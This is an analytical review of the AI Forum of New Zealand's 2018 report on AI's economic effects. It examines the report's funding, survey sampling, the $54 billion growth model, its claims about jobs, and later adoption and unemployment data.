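# The AI Forum of New Zealand's 2018 report "Artificial Intelligence: Shaping a Future New Zealand"

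## Who produced the report and what evidence it gathered

The AI Forum of New Zealand's *Shaping a Future New Zealand* (2018) is a 108-page study of how artificial intelligence (AI) could affect the country's economy and society. Clare Curran, the minister responsible for the government's digital services, launched it on 2 May 2018. The report's three main claims were that AI could raise New Zealand's GDP by up to NZ$54 billion by 2035, that it would not lead to mass unemployment, and that the country, which had no national AI strategy, needed a coordinated one.

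The Forum based the first claim on an economic model and the second mostly on labour statistics and the history of earlier technologies. For the third, it relied heavily on interviews and surveys, and most respondents were already working with AI or thinking of buying it.

### The Forum and its partners

NZTech, the technology industry's association, initiated the Forum, and dozens of the country's leading tech companies were joining as it prepared to launch in Wellington on 7 June 2017, according to Scoop's *NZ aspiring to be southern hemisphere’s AI capital* (2017). Eleven months later it had 43 member organisations, according to Putt's Computerworld New Zealand story *New Zealand unprepared for AI* (2018). Its chair, Stuart Christie, was an investment manager at the New Zealand Venture Investment Fund. The Forum brought together companies, universities and public bodies, and its Figure.NZ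 profile, *AI Forum of New Zealand*, describes it as a not-for-profit funded by its members. Its stated purpose includes promoting the economic opportunities of AI and helping society adapt to the technology. It has since grown to more than 230 member organisations, according to *New Zealand’s state of play*, a page from the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE).

The Forum designed the project and edited the results, while two outside firms did most of the research. IDC, an international technology market research company, ran the interviews and surveys through Monica Collier, Peter Wise and Shane Minogue in its New Zealand office. Sapere Research Group, an Australasian consultancy, handled the economics. Sapere's Hayden Glass and the independent economist Aaron Schiff did the analysis behind the $54 billion figure.

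Sapere also reviewed 58 papers on AI and the economy, and the Forum published that review separately. The AI Forum of New Zealand's *The Potential Economic Impacts of AI* (2018) records that 54 of the papers came from 2016 and 2017. The only one from before 2013 was by the economist Robin Hanson, whose growth model Sapere also used. Ben Reid, the Forum's executive director, then collated everything into a single text. Reid wrote on the night of the launch that the project had taken nearly a year.

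MBIE gave the project what its chief executive, Carolyn Tremain, called "foundational support". The platinum supporters were the bank ANZ, Auckland's economic development agency ATEED, Google, IBM and Microsoft. MBIE's *Digital economy research*, a list of work the ministry has backed, describes the study as "independent market research" and gives no funding figure.

Several of the funders also contributed to the report or reviewed it. Tremain and the heads of ANZ and Microsoft in New Zealand each wrote a foreword. An MBIE team peer-reviewed the economics, and staff from the project partners reviewed drafts in depth. The acknowledgements also credit Schiff and Glass with "economic analysis and peer review", so the analysts did some of the reviewing too. The Forum thanked no reviewers from outside the groups that researched, funded or partnered in the work.

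This matters because the Forum urged large companies to adopt AI faster and wanted help for small ones to follow, and Google, IBM and Microsoft all sold AI services that those companies might buy. The Forum also proposed that regional economic development agencies, of which ATEED was one, deliver AI training to small businesses. It gave itself the roles of "centre of gravity" for public discussion, facilitator of working groups on best practice and home for work on ethics. The report uses a pull quote from Microsoft's book *The Future Computed* and includes the book in a timeline of AI's history that starts with Alan Turing's 1950 paper.

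MBIE had the most complicated position because it helped to fund the research, distributed the survey through its own channels, checked the economics, and belonged to the government that the Forum was advising. Tremain wrote openly of the ministry's hope that supporting the research would help to "dispel the myths surrounding AI and its adoption".

In his introduction Christie called the Forum "a trusted independent body". That seems fair if it means that no single company or ministry ran the Forum, but less so if it means that the Forum had no stake in the findings, since its members, sponsors and host association all stood to gain from wider use of AI. Their interest doesn't make any particular number wrong, but it is a reason to look closely at the researchers' choices, including what to count as AI and whom to ask about it.

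### What counted as AI

The Forum noted that AI had no single agreed definition and wrote its own. It defined AI as advanced digital technologies that let machines match or surpass abilities "that would require intelligence if humans were to perform them". Its long list of examples included learning, sensing, planning, optimising procedures, working autonomously and extracting knowledge from large amounts of data.

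The Forum's survey counted a wide range of software as AI. Its list of the most popular uses among the surveyed organisations included robotic process automation, which is software that carries out routine transactions such as payments and billing. Much of this software follows fixed rules and does not learn. A company that had automated its invoices could therefore count as an adopter, and the adoption figure does not separate it from one that had trained its own model to read medical scans.

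The Forum distinguished more firmly between narrow and general AI. Narrow AI performs a specific task, such as playing chess or answering customers' questions. General AI, which the Forum described as still theoretical, could do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. The Forum considered all working systems in 2018 to be narrow, and it limited the report to narrow AI except where it stated otherwise. In support, it cited a forecast by the research firm Tractica that narrow applications would account for 99.5% of AI spending over the following ten years.

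The choice was reasonable for 2018, and it kept the report out of the argument about superintelligent machines, which the Forum thought was confusing the public. But today's general-purpose language models don't fit comfortably into either half of the Forum's division, because they can write, translate, program and analyse documents without being built for any one of those tasks.

### Whom the researchers asked

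IDC drew on three groups of people, and added news articles, government reports and its own international research.

IDC interviewed 46 people whom the Forum described as "active participants in AI in New Zealand". They came from universities, technology suppliers, consultancies, law, and private and public organisations that used AI. IDC asked them how they defined AI, what opportunities they saw, what was driving or holding back its growth, and what they would recommend. The Forum distilled its recommendations from these interviews. Its list of the interviewees' sectors does not include trade unions or consumer groups, although the study dealt with jobs and with automated decisions about people.

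IDC also ran a 20-question online survey in New Zealand on what firms knew about AI, what they had deployed, and what benefits and difficulties they had experienced. NZTech, IDC and MBIE sent it through their networks, aiming at firms that were using or considering AI.

The third group was 50 New Zealand respondents to IDC's June 2017 survey of the Asia-Pacific region outside Japan. All had a say in AI decisions at companies with at least 100 employees. IDC excluded anyone whose organisation did not intend to adopt AI.

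Over 20% of the organisations surveyed had adopted some form of AI. 52% called AI a game changer for their organisation, now or in the future, and 36% said their board was discussing it. The most common barrier, which 78% named, was that parts of the business did not understand AI or its potential, followed by a lack of clear business cases (48%), education (44%), worries about privacy and security (40%) and poor or disconnected data (38%).

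### Why the results do not describe New Zealand business

A survey of firms that use or are considering AI cannot show how many firms use AI. It can only show how many of the interested ones have got that far. Some figures that the Forum published on boardroom and executive discussion make it possible to see this at work:

| Who was discussing AI | Firms that had deployed AI | Firms still considering it | All respondents |
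|---|---|---|---|
| The board | 58% | 28% | 36% |
| Senior executives | 91% | 46% | 58% |

The figure for all respondents must be an average of the other two columns, weighted by group size. If *d* is the share of respondents that had deployed AI, the board figures give 58*d* + 28(1 − *d*) = 36, so *d* is 8/30, or about 27%. The executive figures give 91*d* + 46(1 − *d*) = 58, so *d* is 12/45, also about 27%.

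The agreement between the two sums suggests that nearly all the firms in the sample were either using AI or considering it, and that firms with no interest in AI were not counted in the average. This also fits the Forum's "over 20%". So the adoption figure probably means that about a quarter of the firms interested in AI had started to use it.

To estimate AI use across the whole economy, one would have to multiply the share of interested firms that used AI by the share of all firms that were interested, and nobody had measured the second share. If it had been one in five (a number chosen only for illustration), about 5% of New Zealand firms would have been using AI. The Forum had reason to think the share was low. It reported from its early market discussions that "very few people or organisations are considering AI".

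The mix of industries was also lopsided, with nearly half of the respondents in information media or telecommunications. The Forum gave two accounts of company size that are hard to reconcile. In the main text it described the respondents as primarily large enterprises with big investments in information technology, but in the appendix it described an even spread, with 30% of the firms having fewer than 20 employees and 16% more than 5,000. The first description may include IDC's regional survey, which left out small companies. Under either account large organisations were heavily overrepresented, since most New Zealand firms have fewer than 20 staff and very few have 5,000.

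The survey's focus on firms with an interest in AI weakens some claims more than others. The finding that few boards were discussing AI holds up fairly well. Only 36% of boards at these firms were doing so, and the share elsewhere was presumably lower, as the Forum itself inferred. The 52% who called AI a game changer are weaker evidence that business saw it as transformative, because nearly half of an unusually keen group did not call it one. The 78% figure is the hardest to interpret. Firms that had considered AI and decided against it might have named cost or the lack of any use for it, but the researchers had set out to survey other firms. The Forum's recommended programme to educate directors would do little for companies with such reasons.

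The Forum acknowledged the problem directly after the adoption figure, warning that the result "may not be truly representative of the economy as a whole". In the appendix, it explained how it had targeted the survey and which sectors dominated. The warning is missing from the "key highlights" page near the front, which a busy minister or journalist would be most likely to read. That page shows the 52%, 44% and 36% figures in large type, with a single footnote, "of survey respondents", and no description of those respondents.

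Reid went further in his launch-night post, writing that AI "is considered a game changer by New Zealand business". Outside readers were more careful. Putt said the adopters were mostly large enterprises, and the New Zealand Law Society's *Report looks at New Zealand AI landscape* mentions that the survey targeted firms considering or using AI.

### The missing sample size

The Forum gave the number of interviews (46), New Zealanders in IDC's regional survey (50) and questions in the online survey (20), but its account of its methods did not include the number of people who answered the online survey. Reid's post, Putt's story and the Law Society's summary do not give that figure either, and the Forum appears never to have published it. The Forum also seldom made clear whether a percentage came from the online survey, the regional survey or both.

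The survey's percentages give a rough minimum for its sample size. Among firms that had deployed AI, 58% reported discussion by the board and 91% reported discussion by senior executives. With ordinary rounding, a group needs at least 33 firms to produce both figures. If these firms made up about 27% of the sample, the sample had well over 100 members, assuming that everyone answered both questions and nobody reweighted the results. With 115 respondents drawn at random, the margin of error on the 36% figure for boards would be about nine percentage points either way. These respondents were not drawn at random, though, and a larger sample would not have corrected for that.

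In 2021 the Forum and MBIE backed another survey. The invitation, Qrious' *What is the State of AI in Aotearoa?* (2021), stated that New Zealand still had "no comprehensive reporting" on how far its organisations had adopted AI. The government only set out in 2026 to measure AI use across what the statistics minister, Simpson (2026), called "a large and representative sample" in *Business AI Use Covered By New National Survey*. Officials planned to approach around 20,000 businesses with six or more employees, which would be legally required to respond.

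Of nearly 10,000 survey respondents, 52% were using AI and a further 18% planned to, according to Xinhua's *New Zealand businesses report productivity gains from AI* (2026). Adoption has probably risen much more steeply since 2018 than the increase from "over 20%" to 52% suggests, because the earlier figure left out the firms least likely to be using AI. Without a sound starting point, nobody can say how much adoption has grown.

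## How the $54 billion estimate was calculated

Sapere estimated what 18 New Zealand industries would produce in 2035 if firms adopted AI, and what they would produce if no firm did. The $54 billion is the difference between the two totals in that year alone, not a sum of gains over the preceding years.

Sapere estimated a range of $22.5 billion to $53.6 billion in 2015 dollars. The AI Forum of New Zealand gave both ends of the range in the main text but only the top, "up to $54 billion", in the executive summary. In the appendix, the Forum described the estimates as the "size of the prize", not as projections. Figure.NZ, which lists the unrounded results in *Estimated economic impact of Artificial Intelligence in New Zealand*, also warns that they "should not be interpreted as forecasts".

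The highest estimate equals about a fifth of New Zealand's 2015 GDP of roughly $250 billion, and the lowest about a tenth. These shares overstate the effect because the economy would have grown by 2035 even without AI. At 2.5% a year, a rate chosen only for illustration, GDP would reach about $410 billion, and AI would add between 5.5% and 13% to that.

Four industries make up 44% of the top estimate: finance ($6.4 billion), manufacturing ($6.3 billion), construction ($5.8 billion) and professional services ($5.0 billion). Agriculture, forestry and fishing accounts for only $1.2 billion, because Sapere counted only the value of freeing up labour, and wages are a small part of the value farming produces. The Forum also hoped precision agriculture would lead to better products, but the estimate doesn't include them.

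### The growth model

Sapere adapted its model from Hanson's 2001 paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, which treats capable machines as a kind of worker that firms can buy. The human workforce grows slowly, but computers get cheaper every year, so the number of machine workers can grow as fast as firms want. The paper ranks all jobs by how large an advantage people have over computers. Computers do the jobs below a certain point in this ranking, and people do the rest. The jobs also support each other, so when machines do their jobs well, people become more valuable in the jobs they keep.

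Sapere used this set-up to calculate a steady-state growth rate for each industry, which is the constant yearly rate at which output grows once the inputs also change at constant rates:

*g* = [*a* + *ρ*(1 − *b*)*h* − *ρbc*] / [1 − *β* − *ρb*]

- *g* is the growth rate of the industry's output.
- *a* is the growth rate of general technology.
- *h* is the growth rate of human labour.
- *c* is the yearly change in the cost of the computers that run AI.
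- *ρ* and *β* are the returns to labour and to other capital, meaning how much output responds to more of each.
- *b* is the substitutable share, the proportion of the industry's human work that AI can take over.

This form of the equation is a reconstruction, derived from the growth equation in section 5 of Hanson's paper by holding *b* constant and using the variables the Forum listed. With *b* set to zero, it reproduces the growth rates the Forum published for manufacturing (0.8%) and construction (4.4%), which checks the part of the equation that doesn't involve AI.

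The top of the fraction adds up three sources of growth: better technology, more people in the jobs that people keep, and cheaper computers in the jobs that AI takes. Computer costs are falling, so *c* is negative, and the minus sign makes it add to growth. The bottom makes this total larger, because extra output pays for more capital and AI, which produce still more output.

Sapere took *h* from official labour figures for 1996 to 2015 and set *c* at −20% a year in every industry. It then chose *a* so that, without AI, each industry would keep growing at its average rate for 1991 to 2015. Firms bought many computers in those years, so the baseline already includes any growth from ordinary computing. Sapere added AI's whole contribution to this baseline, assuming that the older kind of progress would continue.

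Sapere also made one large change to Hanson's idea. Hanson has more jobs becoming worth automating as computer prices fall. In Sapere's version, the set of jobs AI can do stays the same however cheap AI becomes.

### How Sapere set the substitutable share

Sapere started from a 2013 study by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, who had used experts' views to estimate the probability of automation for 702 American occupations. Sapere matched these to the occupations in New Zealand's 2013 census and treated each probability as the share of an occupation's work that AI could do. For example, it assumed that AI could do 60% of the work in an occupation with a 60% chance of automation.

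A 60% chance that machines take over a whole job differs from machines taking over 60% of it. The difference might average out across a large industry, but only if the probabilities were sound, and the AI Forum of New Zealand's literature review contains reasons to doubt that they were. For example, Frey and Osborne rated 98% of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks' jobs as automatable, while a later study by Arntz reported that only 24% of people in those roles could do their work without dealing with others.

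Sapere then reduced the shares in two steps. It first multiplied each industry's share by its absorptive capacity, meaning the ability and incentive of its firms to adopt a new technology. Sapere measured this by the proportion of firms that had restructured to support innovation, reasoning that replacing labour with AI would need similar upheaval.

This measure produced some odd rankings. Arts and recreation came first at 88%, ahead of information media and telecommunications (81%) and finance (71%), while professional services got 43%. The Forum said the yearly rate of such restructuring was typically below 10%, and Sapere used the yearly rate to estimate a five-year rate. At 10% a year, the five-year rate would be at most 50%, even if no firm restructured twice, but 11 of the 18 industries have a higher rate. Either restructuring in those industries was more common than the Forum's description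 suggests, or the estimate includes a step that the Forum did not explain.

Sapere then made a second reduction, multiplying all the figures by 0.2 in the low case and 0.4 in the high case. These multipliers reflect its "assessment of the realistic overall uptake" of AI in New Zealand. The Forum showed no calculation for them, although MBIE's team had reviewed the economics.

### Manufacturing as a worked example

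The published figures for manufacturing imply that Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities averaged about 62% across the sector's workforce. Multiplying by an absorptive capacity of 51% gives 31.5%. The last step reduces this to a substitutable share of 6.3% in the low case and 12.6% in the high case.

The other values for manufacturing are *a* = 0.74%, *h* = −0.54%, *ρ* = 0.40 and *β* = 0.35. Without AI, the numerator is 0.74 − 0.40 × 0.54, or about 0.52. Dividing by the denominator, 0.65, gives growth of 0.8% a year. In the high case, general technology adds 0.74 to the numerator, the shrinking human workforce subtracts 0.19 and cheaper computers add 1.01, for a total of 1.56. The denominator falls to 0.60, so growth is 2.6% a year. In the low case, growth is 1.7% a year.

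Sapere assumed that AI use would follow an S-shaped adoption curve, rising from nothing in 2015 to half of its potential in 2025 and its full potential in 2035. Manufacturing growth moves from the old rate to the new one along the same curve. Over the 20 years, this has about the same effect as ten and a half years of growth at the full AI rate. It leaves manufacturing output in 2035 about 9% above the baseline in the low case and 20% above it in the high case.

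Converting the result to dollars requires the industry's output in 2015. If that was $25 billion, a round number close to what the published results imply, AI would add $2.7 billion in 2035 in the low case and $6.0 billion in the high case. Sapere's own figures were $2.6 billion and $6.3 billion. Matching them exactly would require a 2015 output of $24 billion in the low case and $26 billion in the high case. Both cases should start from the same output, so Sapere's calculation must differ from this reconstruction in some detail, but not by enough to change the overall result.

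The same equation shows how much depended on the cuts to *b*:

| Substitutable share in manufacturing | Where it comes from | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | No AI | 0.8% |
| 6.3% | Sapere's low case | 1.7% |
| 12.6% | Sapere's high case | 2.6% |
| 31.5% | Without the 0.2 or 0.4 multiplier | 5.9% |
| 62% | Without the absorptive capacity cut either | about 14% |
| 100% | AI does all the work | 35% |

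### Which assumptions matter most

Based on the table, the 0.2 and 0.4 multipliers appear to have affected the estimate more than any other assumption. They are a judgement, and they account for the whole difference between the low estimate of $22.5 billion and the high estimate of $53.6 billion. Sapere held every other assumption fixed, so the range does not include the uncertainty in those assumptions.

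One of those was the cost of computing. If it fell by 10% a year instead of 20%, manufacturing in the high case would grow by about 1.8% a year, and AI's contribution to growth would shrink by nearly half. The Forum did not give low and high values for this rate of decline.

Sapere also scaled the returns to labour and capital to add up to 0.75 in every industry, so doubling both would less than double output. The Forum explained that without this step the growth rates would become "unrealistically large". If the returns added up to one, and Sapere recalibrated *a* to keep the baseline the same, manufacturing would grow by 3.9% a year in the high case instead of 2.6%. The adjustment makes the estimate more cautious, but it also means that Sapere set the model to fit its view of a believable answer.

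The assumption about displaced workers is more important for policy. Sapere assumed that they would all move to equally productive tasks in the same industry, which the Forum called "a crucial assumption". For example, a bank clerk replaced by AI would have to find equally productive work in finance. If some displaced workers take less productive jobs or stop working, the gain is smaller. The $54 billion estimate is also no evidence that AI won't cause unemployment, because the model assumes that no displaced workers become unemployed.

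### Hanson's more dramatic result

Hanson was mainly interested in what happens when machines can do nearly everything. In his simplest example, the economy grows by 4.3% a year when computers only assist people. Once machines can substitute for people in general, growth rises to 45% a year and output doubles every 18 months.

While machines do only a small part of the work, human wages rise as long as the economy grows faster than the workforce. Sapere's shares of 3% to 16% are easily small enough for this to apply. But wages may fall once machines can do almost any job, because a person can't earn much more than the price of a machine that would do the same work, and that price keeps falling. Hanson found that wages might drop below subsistence. People could still become richer if they owned enough of the capital, or if customers kept paying extra for human service.

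Hanson considered these estimates conservative because he kept the pace of technological progress fixed. When he let technology improve with experience, reducing the weight of human labour in production from 0.25 to 0.241 cut the economy's doubling time from 16 years to 13 months.

Sapere's model can produce explosive growth, but it gave a moderate estimate because Sapere kept *b* small and progress in general technology constant. This doesn't make the estimate wrong for the narrow AI of 2018, but economists still disagree about both assumptions. Le Quesne, Counsell and Sin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, a literature review for New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation, attribute much of the variation in growth estimates to whether AI only automates existing tasks or also speeds up research. Sapere modelled only the automation of existing tasks.

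### Other estimates

The Forum introduced its own estimate with a global forecast that it wrongly attributed to Accenture, writing that AI was expected to add US$15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2035. The figure comes from PwC's *AI to drive GDP gains of $15.7 trillion with productivity improvements* (2017) and is for 2030. The Accenture paper that the Forum cited was published in October 2016, nine months before PwC announced the figure. On the next page, the Forum correctly reported Accenture's own forecast of US$14 trillion across 12 developed countries by 2035. Its literature review gives the correct source and year for the PwC figure.

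The error does not affect the New Zealand calculation, but PwC's figure measures something broader. According to the literature review, US$9.1 trillion of it comes from consumers buying more and better products, and US$6.6 trillion from productivity. Sapere left out new products, so its estimate could be too low.

The review also covered Chen (2016), which assumed that AI would affect the economy about as much as broadband, mobile phones or industrial robots had, and arrived at a much smaller estimate of 0.15% to 0.3% of global GDP over ten years. Sapere instead followed Accenture, which had combined Hanson's model with Frey and Osborne's probabilities and concluded that AI could double growth rates in developed countries. Much of the result therefore depended on the choice of method rather than on New Zealand data.

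Microsoft and Accenture's *New Zealand's Generative AI opportunity* (2024), which the government's 2025 strategy later used, estimated the gain at $76 billion a year by 2038. That would add 15% to a baseline of $495 billion, in 2023 dollars, and it covers only generative AI, which produces text, images and code. Accenture looked at more than 19,000 work tasks and judged that generative AI could automate 14% of them and help people with another 24%. Microsoft, which sells such tools, had also sponsored the Forum's report.

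Accenture's estimates range from $39 billion to $102 billion, and the lowest is for the scenario with the fastest adoption. In that scenario, firms fully adopt AI within five years and use it only to automate, workers can't adapt their skills, and some become unemployed. In the $76 billion scenario, adoption takes 15 years and everyone finds work. The two scenarios differ in several ways, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from unemployment. The comparison is still a useful check on Sapere's assumption about displaced workers, and it does not support the idea that faster adoption is always better.

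Public First's *The AI Opportunity in New Zealand* gives a figure of $36 billion, or 10% of gross value added, a measure close to GDP. The consultancy's summary doesn't give a target year or name a funder. The two numbers imply an economy of $360 billion, far below Microsoft's baseline for 2038, so Public First probably used a baseline closer to today's economy. Its figure therefore can't be meaningfully ranked against the $54 billion or the $76 billion.

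Tavares (2026), in *AI and New Zealand's Productivity Challenge*, a paper for the International Monetary Fund, which doesn't sell AI products, estimated that AI could raise productivity growth by 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points a year and leave output 6% to 15% higher after about a decade. Output rises by more than productivity because AI makes investment more profitable. The output estimate is close to the 5.5% to 13% that Sapere's figures imply, although it comes from a different model. But Tavares also assumed full employment, so the agreement doesn't support that assumption, which is the weakest part of Sapere's argument.

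### Adoption so far

On Sapere's curve, AI use should have reached 50% of its potential in 2025 and 64.6% in 2026. Official surveys give superficially similar figures. MBIE's *Business Digital Capability* (2026) reports that about half of the 2,508 business owners and managers surveyed in October and November 2025 were using AI. (The text gives 52% as the share using it, but the chart appears to show 52% not using it.) MBIE's *Survey of Business Operations 2026* (2026) reports 52% from a larger official survey in June and July 2026, which had a 49% response rate.

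However, these surveys count firms, while Sapere's curve tracks how much of the replaceable work AI has taken over. A company in which two people draft emails with a chatbot counts as a user in the surveys, even though AI has taken over very little of its work. In the 2025 survey, 37% of businesses used general tools such as ChatGPT, but no more than 5% used AI for any one of customer service, marketing automation, forecasting or operational efficiency, so adoption looks well short of halfway along the curve.

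Xinhua reported that nearly 90% of the AI users in the 2026 survey saw no change in overall employment, and almost 60% said AI had made workers more productive. The published percentages are consistent with Sapere's assumption that firms would move people to other useful tasks, but also with AI not yet having replaced much labour.

The curve puts manufacturing at 64.6% of potential in 2026, which implies that the sector would be growing 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points a year faster than it would without AI. Growth of that size should eventually show up in the national accounts. As of early 2026, Le Quesne and colleagues saw no clear AI-driven surge in aggregate productivity statistics, and they noted that major technologies have usually needed years of investment and reorganisation first. The Forum made the same point about electricity in factories. It allowed 20 to 40 years when it discussed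 job losses, but 20 years for the $54 billion estimate.

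## What the report said about jobs, law and ethics

The $54 billion figure came from a model in which every displaced worker found other productive work, so the model could not support the AI Forum's claim that AI would not lead to mass unemployment. The Forum supported that claim by comparing the number of jobs AI might remove with the much larger number that disappear every year anyway.

### The case against mass unemployment

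The report's argument about jobs starts from a 2015 prediction by the New Zealand Institute of Economic Research (NZIER), an independent think tank, that 46% of the country's jobs would disappear over the coming decades. NZIER had applied Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities to local data. The Forum asked how quickly the losses could come and did not try to produce its own figure for the total.

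The Forum expected New Zealand firms to take 20 to 40 years to adopt AI, in two stages. Most would need 10 to 15 years to start using it, based on mobile phones, household broadband and business use of information technology, which had each taken about 13 years to spread through the country. Firms would then need another 10 to 25 years to reorganise, because a new technology does little for a firm that keeps its old processes. In 2012, for example, 96% of New Zealand businesses used the internet but only 34% sold anything online.

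As a worst case, the Forum supposed that AI would eliminate a million jobs in that time. This is about 42% of the 2.4 million jobs that its figures imply for 2015, a little below NZIER's 46%. Normal market changes would eliminate "more than 10 million" jobs over the same period, so AI would account for about 10% of the total. This worst case is harsh by the Forum's own standards, since Sapere's growth model had AI taking over only 3% to 16% of each industry's work by 2035.

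The Forum also relied on history. Nearly 40% of New Zealanders worked in farming, forestry and fishing at the end of the 19th century, and about 7% do now. In 1966 the country had 21,000 typists and stenographers, and almost all of those jobs have gone. The Forum wrote that big shifts between sectors had not caused large-scale unemployment. But the move out of farming took more than a century, long enough for much of it to happen as older workers retired and younger ones chose other jobs. Manufacturing later declined faster, and unemployment passed 10% in the early 1990s, during that decline.

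### Checking the arithmetic

The Forum took its figures for job churn, the normal yearly creation and elimination of jobs, from Stats NZ, the national statistics agency. The last column and last row below are calculated from these figures.

| Year | Jobs created | Jobs eliminated | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 512,520 | 469,180 | 43,340 |
| 2014 | 529,240 | 476,210 | 53,030 |
| 2015 | 558,650 | 507,800 | 50,850 |
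| 2016 | 583,370 | 522,930 | 60,440 |
| Average | 545,945 | 494,030 | 51,915 |

At the average rate, the economy eliminates about 10 million jobs in 20 years and 20 million in 40. A million jobs lost to AI would be 10% of the 20-year total and 5% of the 40-year total. The Forum's "key highlights" page gives 10% over 40 years, which made the Forum's case look weaker than its data allowed.

A bigger problem is that the figures include seasonal and temporary changes, so a fruit-picking job that ends every autumn and returns every summer can add to the total each year. That is very different from a typist losing a job in an occupation that is disappearing. High churn is therefore weak evidence of how well the economy would absorb lasting job losses.

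Job losses from AI are better compared with the 52,000 jobs a year that the economy was adding than with the half a million it was eliminating. A million losses over 20 years would be 50,000 a year, or nearly all of the net gain. Over 40 years, they would be 25,000 a year, or about half. The Forum considered whether AI losses would come on top of normal churn and called this "a relatively modest influence". It is modest compared with the number of jobs eliminated each year, but if nothing replaced the lost jobs, employment would almost stop growing in the 20-year case, even if the population kept rising.

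A lot depends on new jobs, and the Forum's evidence for them was thin. It calculated that jobs in information and communications technology would grow from 72,208 in 2015 to at least 300,000 by 2055 if past growth continued, and it accepted that AI would account for only some of these. It also cited American research showing that about 500,000 people in 2014 worked in occupations that hadn't existed in 1999, which was 3% of job growth over the period. If the pattern holds, most replacement jobs will be in existing occupations, and the Forum did not estimate how many such jobs there would be.

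It had somewhat better support from an Australian study of recent decades, which found that the total amount of work had grown since computers arrived and that job turnover had not risen with their use. This is good evidence about computers, but it applies to AI only if AI affects work in a similar way.

### Support for people who lose their jobs

The Forum accepted that technology could do significant and lasting harm to individual workers, but saw "no obvious reason" why existing support policies would not cope. Its own chapter on society contains a reason, in findings by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The OECD found that displaced New Zealanders usually find work again within two years but lose more of their earnings than displaced workers elsewhere. Most displaced New Zealanders don't qualify for the means-tested unemployment benefit, half get no redundancy pay, and very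 few get help from programmes for returning to work.

The Forum's recommendations included the OECD's suggestions, among them unemployment insurance, longer notice periods and more help with training. These suggestions are hard to reconcile with the view that current policies were adequate. In 2022 the government proposed an income insurance scheme, to be run by the Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), but it shelved the scheme the following year, and the next government stopped work on it.

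The Forum also wrote that policy would need a rethink if evidence of substantial harm emerged. It suggested discussing the "trigger points" for further action but did not propose any. If it had named a rate of unemployment, a fall in entry-level hiring or a rise in redundancies, later governments would have had something to check.

### What has happened to jobs

The prediction has held so far. Unemployment reached 5.7% in the September 2026 quarter, according to News Wire's *New Zealand unemployment rises to 5.7%, highest since 2015* (2026). That is high for New Zealand but not mass unemployment. The economy has also been weak, so the rate is poor evidence of AI's effect on jobs.

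The Forum's two-stage timetable looks half right. Tavares cites an estimate that around 40% of working-age New Zealanders actively used AI tools in 2025, about three years after generative AI took off. AI seems to be spreading much faster than mobile phones and broadband, which took 13 years to reach nearly everyone. Reorganisation has been much slower. *New Zealand firms struggle to scale AI across business* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a survey by the IT services company Datacom in which 91% of organisations used some form of AI but only 4% said that it had transformed their core operations. A year earlier, 8% had said so. These survey results are the strongest support for the Forum's argument, and they don't depend on the churn figures.

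Official data show the same pattern. *AI Has Not Changed How Many People Businesses Employ* (Strydom, 2026), a commentary on employment law, reports that most firms using AI in the government's 2026 survey saw no change in employment, but 46% said AI had automated tasks their workers used to do, and 24% said it had created new tasks. Among firms where AI changed the skills needed, 66% retrained existing staff and 22% hired new workers.

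The AI Forum's later survey, *AI in Action* (2025), is less comforting. In it, 14% of organisations attributed job losses to AI, up from 7% in each of the previous two surveys, and 45% of adopters reported taking on fewer new staff. The Forum linked the losses to the recession, saying that many businesses were banking their savings instead of expanding. That may be right, but AI could still be a cause, since a firm short of money has more reason to use it to cut its wage bill.

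The survey also had only 166 valid responses, so 14% is about 23 organisations. If the earlier surveys were of similar size, the doubling amounts to about a dozen more. 43% of the responses came from professional, scientific and technical services. The Forum weighed the losses against the 55% of respondents who, it said, had seen new roles created. But the question on its chart was whether AI had created "career opportunities for your employees", and an employer could say yes because of a promotion.

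Reduced hiring can hurt people without eliminating any existing jobs, and those looking for their first job would notice it first. Unemployment in the year to June 2026 was 25.3% among 15- to 19-year-olds and 12% among those aged 20 to 24, compared with 3.5% for everyone older, according to News Wire's *One in four New Zealand teenagers looking for work is unemployed* (2026). The figures come from NZIER, the source of the 46% estimate. *Youth unemployment at 'crisis level' and AI may mean recovery is tough* (Edmunds, 2026) reports that NZIER said economic recovery alone was unlikely to help young people and that AI had added to the uncertainty. NZIER also pointed to weak hiring and changes to migrant visas, so nobody can yet say how much of the problem is due to AI.

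The weakest part of the Forum's case is now its assumption that AI resembles earlier technologies. The Forum expected machines to take over routine tasks and leave people with work that needed creativity and critical thinking. AI systems now write and program, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Tavares similarly points out that AI affects cognitive and analytical work, which earlier automation mostly did not affect, and estimates that about 60% of New Zealand workers are in occupations exposed to AI.

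Roughly half of those are in jobs where AI is more likely to replace people than to help them. Tavares puts this group at 27% of all workers in one place and about a third in another. The breakdown by sex, 35.8% of women and 21.2% of men, fits the lower figure better. Many of these women do clerical work. These figures don't mean the jobs will disappear, but the record of mobile phones and broadband is weak evidence that they won't.

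### Bias and unexplained decisions

The AI Forum of New Zealand explained bias mostly through foreign examples. A tool used by American judges gave black defendants higher risk scores for reoffending. Commercial face-analysis software worked much better on lighter faces than on darker ones. An AI judge in a beauty contest chose 44 winners from 6,000 entrants, and all but one were white. The Forum blamed the data used to train such systems and the choices of their developers. Elsewhere it listed less biased decisions among the benefits of AI. Some systems can reduce bias while others add to it, but the report did not explain how a firm could tell which kind it was buying.

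The report's main local case was ACC, which runs New Zealand's no-fault injury insurance scheme and used a predictive model to help its case managers with claims. In 2017 journalists raised concerns that the model might be biased or that ACC might be using it to push people back to work before they had recovered. ACC replied that the tool only predicted how long recovery would typically take, and that medical providers decided when a client could return. It did not explain how the system reached its predictions.

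The Forum concluded that trust in AI required transparency, especially in public services. It did not establish whether the model was accurate or biased, so the case shows a failure to explain but does not prove an injustice. Researchers at the University of Otago had just proposed a public agency to list and test the government's predictive tools. The Forum described the idea in a text box but left it out of its recommendations.

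The Forum thought the need to explain private systems' decisions should depend on the stakes, and be greater for medical treatment than for shopping suggestions. It also included a stricter view from IBM's David Kenny, without saying whether it agreed. Kenny said that companies unable to explain an algorithm's decisions should not have it on the market. His rule might have kept many AI products of 2018 off the market, since the Forum noted that deep neural networks are particularly hard to explain.

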